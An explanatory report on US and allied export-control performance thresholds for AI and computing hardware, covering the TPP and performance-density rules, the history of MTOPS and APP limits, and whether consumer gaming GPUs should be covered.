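# Performance thresholds for computing hardware, and whether they should cover consumer and gaming GPUs

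## Why governments control computing hardware, and where consumer GPUs come in

A performance threshold for computing hardware is a legal limit above which exporting a chip or computer requires a government license. The most important thresholds today apply to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States set them, chiefly with China in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the stated intent is to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and the means of making them, and so to curtail the computing and AI work that depends on those chips. Part of the concern is military, since Chinese policy seeks to use commercial advances in semiconductors and AI for military purposes.

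Most of these processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic over millions of pixels. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, need similar arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to the years around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. Chip makers have since developed a separate line of GPUs for data centers, but they still sell the original kind for gaming. The two lines overlap in speed, so a threshold meant for data centers can also cover gaming GPUs, and governments have to decide whether it should.

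### Compute, training and inference

Specialists use "compute" to mean computing power, and they measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse. They measure a chip's speed in operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. They measure the work that goes into an AI system as a total number of operations, however long those took. Chip speed is related to total operations in the same way that kilometers per hour are related to kilometers.

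Training produces the model. A computer runs examples through a neural network, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce that error, repeating the process across a vast stock of text or images. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the computer runs it through the parameters to produce an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but users ask for a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2021 in which Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 80 to 90 percent of the AI work on their hardware.

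Training forces developers to gather chips in one place. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer models have long surpassed, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Sastry and colleagues assume that developers get 30 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 2,100 years to train GPT-4. Twenty thousand of them, the size of a cluster that Amazon had announced by early 2024, would finish in about 39 days if adding chips did not reduce efficiency.

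When chips work together on a large model, each handles its own portion of the data or its own slice of the model, and they must exchange results before any of them can take the next step. A slow link between them therefore leaves expensive processors idle. Memory is also a constraint, because a large model's parameters and intermediate results do not fit on one chip.

Demand for chips has also grown faster than chips have improved. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips.

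### A data center GPU and a consumer GPU side by side

| | Consumer GPU | Data center GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | Thousands of small units working in parallel; recent models add units for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, and for lighting effects in games | The same basic design, with more capacity for matrix multiplication |
| Memory | Ordinary graphics memory (GDDR), enough for a game's scenery | Usually several times as much; the top models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor |
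| Memory bandwidth | High by the standards of a personal computer | Higher again, by a multiple on models with HBM |
| Interconnect | The computer's general-purpose expansion slot | On the top models, dedicated links between GPUs, such as Nvidia's NVLink |
| Physical form | A card with its own fans and monitor sockets | A module or card for a server, often eight to a machine |
| Price | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Often tens of thousands of dollars |

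Memory bandwidth matters because a chip can't do arithmetic on numbers until they reach its arithmetic units. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed of inference. Interconnect, the link between chips, matters most for training on many chips at once. After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, the company first responded by making a version for China, the A800, with the interconnect speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States restricted the A800 a year later.

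The table describes the two ends of a range, and real products fall in between. Neither a chip's silicon nor its memory type reliably shows which customers it is for. Nvidia's L20, announced for China in 2023, is a modified AD102, the same silicon used in the GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card. For the B30, a later model for China, Nvidia planned to use GDDR7 memory instead of the HBM that American rules restrict.

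### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, make the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of an AI system (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by very few suppliers. They make this claim only for data center chips. Extending it to hardware that households buy by the million takes some care, because the four properties do not apply equally well to it.

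Detectability suffers most with consumer GPUs. A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building the size of several football fields, so its owner needs permits and a large power supply. An owner could still put the data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show whether the machines inside are doing AI work. A gaming computer, by contrast, runs off a household socket and looks the same whether its owner is playing a game or fine-tuning a model. Gaming cards start to become detectable through their electricity use only when someone collects thousands of them in a warehouse.

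Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms are not. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Gaming cards are physical objects like H100s, and two people cannot use a card's full capacity at once. But a government can deny someone data center compute by working through a small number of cloud companies, whereas gaming cards have millions of owners, any of whom may resell. Sastry and colleagues make a similar concession about the chips in smartphones and other personal devices, which they think are too dispersed for any single actor to control.

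Gaming cards are only partly quantifiable. A regulator can check a card's speed and memory on its specification sheet as easily as an H100's. It is harder to establish how many cards one buyer has accumulated, because nobody keeps a register of purchases from shops and resale sites, whereas inspectors can count the chips in a data center.

The supply of consumer GPUs is almost as concentrated as that of data center chips, at least until the GPUs leave the factory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 percent of contract chip manufacturing at the smallest scales in 2020, and Nvidia has had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPU designs. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a shorter statement of the same case, add that this concentration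 makes chips easier to detect and to withhold. Nvidia is also the leading designer of gaming GPUs. A government can therefore regulate consumer GPUs through their maker, even where it cannot regulate their owners.

The case for controlling hardware weakens over time, as its proponents acknowledge. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and better chips reduce the price of that compute, so each year the same capability can be achieved with smaller and less visible machines. Proponents reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as scaling continues to improve them. That is a good reply for a government worried about the most advanced models, but it helps much less if the danger lies in a fixed capability that keeps getting cheaper.

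### How an export control works

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Most American commercial exports do not need a license. According to BIS's *Commodity Jurisdiction* page, whether an item needs one depends on its classification, its destination, the end user and the end use.

An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a technical description. The exporter classifies an item by finding the entry that fits it. The entry for advanced computing chips, ECCN 3A090, includes a performance threshold, so a chip's score helps determine whether it fits the description. Items that fit no entry may be classified as EAR99, and according to BIS's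 *What is an ECCN?* they can be exported without a license in most situations.

The exporter then looks up the destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and each reason usually corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. An X in that column for the destination means that the shipment needs a license unless a license exception applies. BIS gives the example of an invented item worth $10,000 being shipped to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, so the national security control triggers the license requirement. BIS's *Part 740* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise require a license. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't cover this item because the limit for its entry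 is $5,000. Another exception may still apply, depending on its conditions. If none does, the exporter applies to BIS for a license.

BIS has a separate list of destinations where advanced chips require a license, which it rewrote in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three existing groups of countries, including the arms-embargoed Country Group D:5, which contains China. It also lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which were added because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Another firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also lists the United Arab Emirates as an addition. Certain American-owned buyers in Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries are exempt, as are certain transactions among preapproved entities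 in the Emirates. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide and which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

A license is also required, wherever the chips are going, if a company involved has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS can approve exports that require a license. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though the threshold still triggers that review.

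### One chip, many chips, or one training run

A legislator can set a threshold for a single chip, a group of chips, or the compute used to train one model.

The American threshold for a single chip uses total processing performance (TPP), which combines the chip's peak speed with the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Exporters can calculate TPP from the chip's specifications before shipping. But TPP doesn't account for quantity, so a gaming card in a home computer has the same score as an identical card in a cluster of ten thousand.

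Group thresholds apply to the combined performance of many chips. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data center that provides companies based in Macau or D:5 countries with more than 12 million TPP in total, the capacity of about 760 H100s. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to prevent companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. A household with one graphics card is far below this threshold. However, applying the threshold requires someone to find out how many chips a data center makes available, and to whom.

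A training threshold counts the operations used to train a model, whether the developer used H100s or gaming cards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Customs officers have nothing to inspect under a training threshold, and the regulator depends largely on what developers and cloud companies report. The executive order also had a group threshold, for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

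### Whether to include consumer GPUs

The American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 focused on data center hardware and made exceptions for consumer-grade chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls in this way. They estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to them would leave almost all computing unaffected.

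They also point out that consumer chips keep getting faster, and that no basic engineering limit prevents someone from training models on many linked gaming GPUs. In 2024 they considered training across widely scattered machines technically infeasible, but they thought the performance penalty of using gaming hardware "may not be significant enough to deter a motivated actor". If they are right, exempting consumer GPUs leaves a substitute for controlled chips on open sale. There is some reason to expect buyers and sellers to look for one, since the Congressional Research Service reports that both Nvidia and AMD responded to earlier thresholds with chips for China that fell just below them. Gaming cards are a better substitute for running a finished model than for training a new one, because running a model puts far less demand on the links between chips.

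Including consumer GPUs creates different problems. A licensing office can examine a few hundred large orders for data center chips, but it cannot vet everyone who buys a graphics card. Tracking the cards after sale would raise the privacy and civil liberties risks that Heim and colleagues associate with intrusive controls on compute. Some misuse would also require too little hardware for any plausible threshold to prevent it. In an experiment that Sastry and colleagues cite, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters Meta had published, with $200 and one GPU. Wider controls could mainly hinder buyers who want thousands of cards, but a customs officer cannot use a per-card performance figure to distinguish those buyers from retailers restocking.

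## Earlier limits on computer speed, and how consumer machines overtook them

Governments were already controlling computers by speed in the 1980s. They were worried about nuclear weapons design, encryption and military operations rather than AI, and the limits applied to whole computers instead of chips. By 2000, ordinary desktop computers and game consoles had passed limits that officials had written for supercomputers.

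### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Western allies founded the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members shared a list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress. Supercomputers suited this system because only a few existed and American firms made almost all of them.

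Japan, the other important maker of supercomputers, agreed with the United States in 1984 to coordinate sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom didn't cover. The agreement worked only if both governments kept to the same limit. In 1993 the United States raised its limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500.

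CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is looser. Its members agree on lists of controlled goods and tell each other about sales and refusals, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and may approve a sale that another has refused. The lists still matter because members write the agreed thresholds into their own law.

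### How MTOPS worked

MTOPS was the unit of a metric called composite theoretical performance, or CTP. "Theoretical" meant the highest speed that the design allowed, whatever the computer achieved on a real program. An exporter worked out a rate for each processor and then combined the rates with a formula, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006):

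CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP₁ is the rate of the fastest processor. The coefficients C discount the rates of the other processors, because adding a second processor rarely doubles a computer's useful speed. C was 0.75 for processors that shared memory, so four such processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each scored 1,000 + 3 × 750, or 3,250 MTOPS.

For processors with separate memories, the coefficient fell in steps as the number of processors grew, down to 0.30 for those beyond the 256th. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second could reduce it further, but faster links did not raise it.

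### How often the limit rose

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, and exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were effectively forbidden. Tier 3 covered about 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

The table shows the American limits, using those for tier 3 from 1996 to 2002. The figures up to 2002 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The last two rows come from the 2006 rule and from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Those rows are in weighted teraflops, the unit that replaced MTOPS. A weighted teraflop is a trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, adjusted for processor type.

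| Date | Exports above this level needed a license |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (enforced from early 2000) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
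| January 2002 (in effect from March) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted five revisions to the export limits on computer speed between 1993 and August 2000. Two more followed by early 2002. Over the six years from January 1996, the limit for a civilian buyer in China rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

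The new limits were based largely on commercial computers that were about to be released. In August 2000 the White House expected computers with eight processors and a score of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so it set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the score of a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors.

### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, at the end of August 1999. It advertised the machine as a supercomputer and made a television commercial showing it surrounded by tanks. The G4 exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for tier 3 countries. Above that speed, military buyers needed a license, and sellers had to notify the Commerce Department of a sale to any buyer and give other agencies ten days to object. The Clinton administration had announced in July that the license and notification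 limits would both rise to 6,500 MTOPS. But under a 1997 law, the notification limit could not change until six months after the President had justified the increase to Congress, and that period had not ended when Apple launched the G4.

The advertising exaggerated the obstacle. The license limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was still 7,000 MTOPS, and even a year later, GAO put the fastest mass-market processor at between 3,000 and 4,000. A Chinese business could therefore buy a G4 without a license if no agency objected. But the notification rule, which Congress had passed out of concern about supercomputers, now applied to a computer people bought for magazine design.

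Japan's trade ministry placed Sony's PlayStation 2 under export control in April 2000, a few weeks after the console went on sale there. Officials thought its image processing was fast enough to help guide a missile. A missile would need only one console's processor, so a limit on large collections of machines would not have addressed that concern. Sony still launched the console in North America and Europe that autumn, which suggests the control did little to restrict ordinary sales.

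### What made a computer controllable

By then, the American government had been paying for research on this problem for several years. The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study of whether the premises behind supercomputer controls still held. The study concluded that exporting countries could not effectively control certain computers, and tried to establish where control stopped being possible.

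Under this approach, a workable threshold has to be higher than the speed of the computers that governments can't control, since otherwise it burdens sellers without stopping buyers. It also has to be lower than the speed that important military applications require, or computers fast enough for those applications go uncontrolled. As consumer products improve, the speed of uncontrollable computers rises toward the speed those applications require, and once it passes that point, no threshold can meet both conditions.

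Whether a computer could be controlled depended on how its maker built and sold it. Traditional supercomputers were large and expensive, and their few owners relied on the manufacturer for software and support, so the seller usually knew where each machine was. Mass-market computers were harder to track because they were getting smaller, cheaper and easier to install without help. The White House called their processors uncontrollable in 2000, when manufacturers expected to produce tens of thousands of chips and systems a month.

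American inspectors had trouble checking even the larger machines, and nobody could have run such a system for desktop computers. China allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress of a backlog of about 700 inspections, though some of those computers were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

Clustering made the problem worse, because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers to match the performance of a controlled one. GAO reported that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It published a photograph of one in India, a tier 3 country. Based on this evidence, GAO called the whole system ineffective and added that no better way of measuring individual computers would fix it.

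The auditors objected just as strongly to how the government chose its thresholds. No law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials used to justify each increase. The government had also neglected the upper bound. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report to Congress in August 2000 discussed only 22 applications and did not explain what the United States would lose if China or Russia could run them.

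The administration's method could be defended on the grounds that a license requirement protects no one if the government cannot control the product, whatever its military value. That argument justifies lifting a useless control, but it doesn't show whether the sales are safe. For some military work, the two bounds had already crossed. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

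### What the old controls delayed

Speed limits may have worked before their failures in the 1990s. McLoughlin and Fergusson credit CoCom with holding back the Soviet bloc, citing the "woeful state" of its technology after the Cold War. The bloc's economies had other problems, so it is hard to say how much CoCom contributed. Still, conditions favored the limits, since supercomputers were scarce and the main suppliers cooperated.

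Controls on individual machines also allowed officials to undo some illegal sales. Russia evaded American licensing to obtain 16 IBM computers for the nuclear weapons center at Sarov, then moved them to a commercial computing center in 1999 after two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and the machine was back in the United States that November. Both cases involved a small number of large machines that American officials could identify.

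Clusters were also a poorer substitute than their scores suggested. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Its owner had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data among the computers, disks and archives. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff did much of this by hand. Controls could therefore force a foreign laboratory to spend more time and skilled labor even when they failed to deny it computing power.

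Besides computing power, simulating a nuclear explosion requires data and computer codes that come partly from real tests. Few countries have them, so computing power was not always the limiting factor. A supercomputer helps most in a country that has already tested weapons and wants to conduct fewer tests or hide its progress. For a country that has never tested a weapon, denying access to test data may matter more than denying access to supercomputers.

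American manufacturers argued that sales lost to the controls would reduce their research budgets and help foreign competitors. McLoughlin and Fergusson found little support for this in the trade with China, which bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3 percent of such exports. License applications for computer goods, technology and software bound for China totaled $35 million in fiscal year 2004. These figures don't measure how much more China would have bought without controls, and the limits were already high by 2004. In November 1999, when the limits were much lower, GAO reported that 141 computers going to certain sensitive countries had required a license, 3.4 percent of the total it examined.

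The government sometimes relaxed its limits earlier than it needed to. GAO found in another report, *Export Controls* (2001), that the administration had not adequately justified the increase to 85,000 MTOPS. It reached the same conclusion about the increase to 190,000, which relied on an industry forecast that servers with 32 Itaniums would soon be common. IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies the auditors surveyed, Unisys, had such a server. Officials who try to stay ahead of consumer products depend on sales forecasts from companies that benefit from higher limits.

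### Weighted teraflops

By 2001, most critics wanted to drop MTOPS, but they disagreed about what should replace it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no single number could measure a computing system, and that the controls should end along with the metric. Defenders of MTOPS thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

The US government looked for a metric that would separate specialized supercomputers from machines built from ordinary parts. It considered formulas that included memory and interconnect speed, but these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. It settled on adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar members adopted the metric in December 2005, and the United States put it into effect in April 2006.

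APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. These are long numbers with a movable decimal point, which scientists use in precise simulations. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of these operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second to get a rate, R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight, W, and adds up the results for the whole computer:

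APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflect how the two types performed on a range of real applications.

Suppose a computer has 64 ordinary processors, each capable of 4 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second. Each processor's R is 8 billion operations per second, or 0.008 teraflops, which becomes 0.0024 after weighting. The computer scores 64 × 0.0024, or about 0.15 weighted teraflops, well below the 2006 limit of 0.75. It would need 313 of these processors to exceed the limit, but only 105 vector processors of the same speed.

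The new metric deliberately excluded short-number arithmetic. Cheap PC processors had added a lot of it to handle sound and video, and the Bureau of Industry and Security found that it could double a computer's apparent scientific ability under MTOPS. The bureau expected the change to reduce license applications for high performance computers by about 90 percent. That came to only six fewer applications in six months, because few exports still required a license under the old limit.

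The new system barely covered graphics processors. Exporters did not count processors limited to video display when calculating APP. A separate limit applied to graphics accelerators, based on how fast they could draw lines, but it was in a lower entry on the control list, one that the United States maintained for anti-terrorism reasons. That entry's limit for computers was 0.00001 weighted teraflops, about the performance of an Intel 386, a PC processor from the 1980s.

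APP can also understate the speed of a cluster of consumer machines, because under the rules exporters do not add up processors that communicate over a local area network. In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory completed a cluster in Rome, New York, made of about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles and some servers and graphics processors. It cost about $2 million and could perform roughly 500 trillion operations per second, mostly on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The consoles' only wired network connection was ordinary Ethernet, so a foreign copy with the same connections would have had no combined APP score for its consoles.

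The console cluster is good evidence that a capable buyer could turn consumer parts into a military computer. The Air Force used it for work such as processing radar images, which can be divided into pieces that each console handles separately. Simulations whose parts must constantly exchange results would have been harder to run over the connections between consoles.

APP remains in force for whole computers under ECCN 4A003. The Wassenaar members have raised its limit several times, including at the meeting whose decisions *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* implemented in American law. The limit rose from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops on March 14, 2023, because servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the old limit and banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the new limit to last a few years and not to change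 the number of license applications. BIS still listed APP among its defined terms in August 2026, but for AI chips it uses total processing performance, which also counts the operations on shorter numbers that APP excludes.

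## How the current US chip threshold is calculated

Neural networks can work with imprecise arithmetic, so developers can store a model's parameters as 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality. A chip can do many more operations on these short numbers than on long ones in the same time, but APP does not count the short operations. When BIS wrote its first threshold for AI chips in October 2022, it needed a measure that included them without treating a 4-bit multiplication as equal to a 64-bit one, so it multiplied a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits.

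### The October 2022 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090 with two conditions. The entry covered a chip only if it met both:

- a score of 4,800 or more, which exporters found by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the bit length of the operation;
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, adding both directions and leaving out the connection to working memory.

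A chip could reach a score of 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits. The transfer-rate requirement excluded gaming cards. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, released that month, scored about 5,300, but its only connection to other chips is the computer's expansion slot, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had to lower only one of those figures to keep selling the chip in China, so it made the A800, which has the A100's speed but slower links. It made the H800 in the same way from the newer H100, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon in the A800 and H800 as basically identical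 to that in the originals. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, yet Nvidia could sell it in China without a license. Slower links lengthen the pauses in which chips exchange results, but programmers can hide part of that delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for its models and made up for much of the lost bandwidth with such techniques.

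### What changed in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned that chips outside its rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This explanation fits the A800 and H800 well. In its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) replaced the old conditions, which had included separate calculations for digital and analog circuits, with two simpler paragraphs.

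The new paragraphs contain no transfer rate, so slow links no longer exempt a fast chip. They call the speed score total processing performance (TPP) and add a second measure, performance density, for chips that score below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the entry in February 2025, in a correction to the due diligence rule, with these thresholds:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
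|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that fits any row falls under the entry, unless it scores below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor markets it for data centers. Paragraph b covers slower chips. In the 2025 text, BIS allowed data center chips in paragraph b a license exception that was unavailable to those in paragraph a. BIS's January 2026 rule cites the same definition of TPP, and the agency's November 2026 limit on data centers uses the same unit.

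### Calculating TPP

The formula for one processing unit is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist largely of these computations, because each artificial neuron multiplies each of its many inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. The formula has a 2 in it because chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually apply the formula by multiplying the TOPS figure on a datasheet by the bit length.

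The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. In 2022, BIS used the longest input or output, which created a problem for chips that multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. These operations now count as 16 bits.

Most AI chips work at several bit lengths, and the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, so the TPP is the same. At 64 bits it performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 4,300. Nvidia therefore could not have lowered the H800's TPP by slowing its 64-bit arithmetic. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

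BIS requires exporters to use only a chip's speed for dense matrices, with no zeros skipped. Many AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, a feature known as sparsity, and datasheets often give the higher speed this allows. Nvidia's hardware does this when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, which doubles the advertised speed. Developers have to prepare a model specially to get that pattern of zeros.

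### Performance density and chips with several dies

A die is a single piece of silicon, and chip makers increasingly put two or more in one package. For TPP, the exporter adds up the processing units on all of them. Performance density then relates that total to the amount of advanced silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area, in square millimeters, includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the raised designs that manufacturers adopted around the 16-nanometer generation. Memory dies and logic dies made on older processes do not count, so a company cannot lower the chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon to the package.

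Suppose a company splits a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters into two chips, each with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimeters. Each half is below 4,800, and a buyer could install them side by side and recover most of the original's performance. But each half has the same performance density as the original, 7.5, so it still falls under paragraph a if the company sells it for data centers.

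Parts of a die that the maker has switched off still count toward its area. A company can therefore lower a chip's performance density by disabling much of the die, though it must still manufacture a large die and can sell only a fraction of its speed. Nvidia did this with the H20, a version of the H100 for China.

### TPP and performance density of example chips

The table uses speeds and die areas from Nvidia's specifications or, for some of the China models, from press reports. All speeds exclude sparsity.

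| Chip | Peak speed × bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 239 × 8 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 193 × 8 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 × 8 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D | 589 × 8 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 |
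| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090D | 1,188 × 4 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 |

The A100 is just above both limits in paragraph a, which suggests that BIS used it as the reference point. Nvidia's later data center chips for China are just below the limits in paragraph b. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for one row of the entry, and its density of 2.9 is too low for the other. The L20's density is also too low, at 3.1 against a minimum of 3.2, and the L2's TPP is too low for it to be covered at any density. Del Sozzo and colleagues list these three as the fastest chips Nvidia could export under the 2025 text, and note that Nvidia designed them mainly for export.

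TPP is harder to calculate for gaming cards because Nvidia advertises them in "AI TOPS" without always making the bit length clear. It gives 3,352 for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for the RTX 5090D, the version for China. Both appear to be 4-bit speeds with sparsity, so the calculation halves them and multiplies by 4. The result for the 5090D is 4,750, just 50 points below the threshold, which is good evidence that this reading is correct. Treating 3,352 as a dense 8-bit speed would give the RTX 5090 a TPP of nearly 27,000, well above an H100's.

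Nvidia's marketing figure, AI TOPS, also exaggerates progress between generations. The RTX 4090's 1,321 AI TOPS is an 8-bit speed and the RTX 5090's figure is a 4-bit speed, so the 5090 looks two and a half times as fast, although its TPP is only 27 percent higher.

The RTX 5090D's density of 6.3 still exceeds paragraph a's threshold of 5.92, but the paragraph doesn't cover it because Nvidia sells it as a gaming card. A data center card with the same TPP and die would need a license.

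### Checking a chip maker's figures

BIS assumes that a chip's speed is the highest value its maker claims in a manual or brochure. That works for Nvidia, which publishes detailed specifications and has customers who test them. It works less well when a little-known company designs a chip and pays a foundry such as TSMC to make it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security found that such companies could misstate a chip's performance and that foundries had trouble catching them. A contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file, and even an engineer with access to the file may struggle to work out the finished chip's performance. A customer can also order dies that look harmless separately and have another firm package them into a chip that exceeds the threshold.

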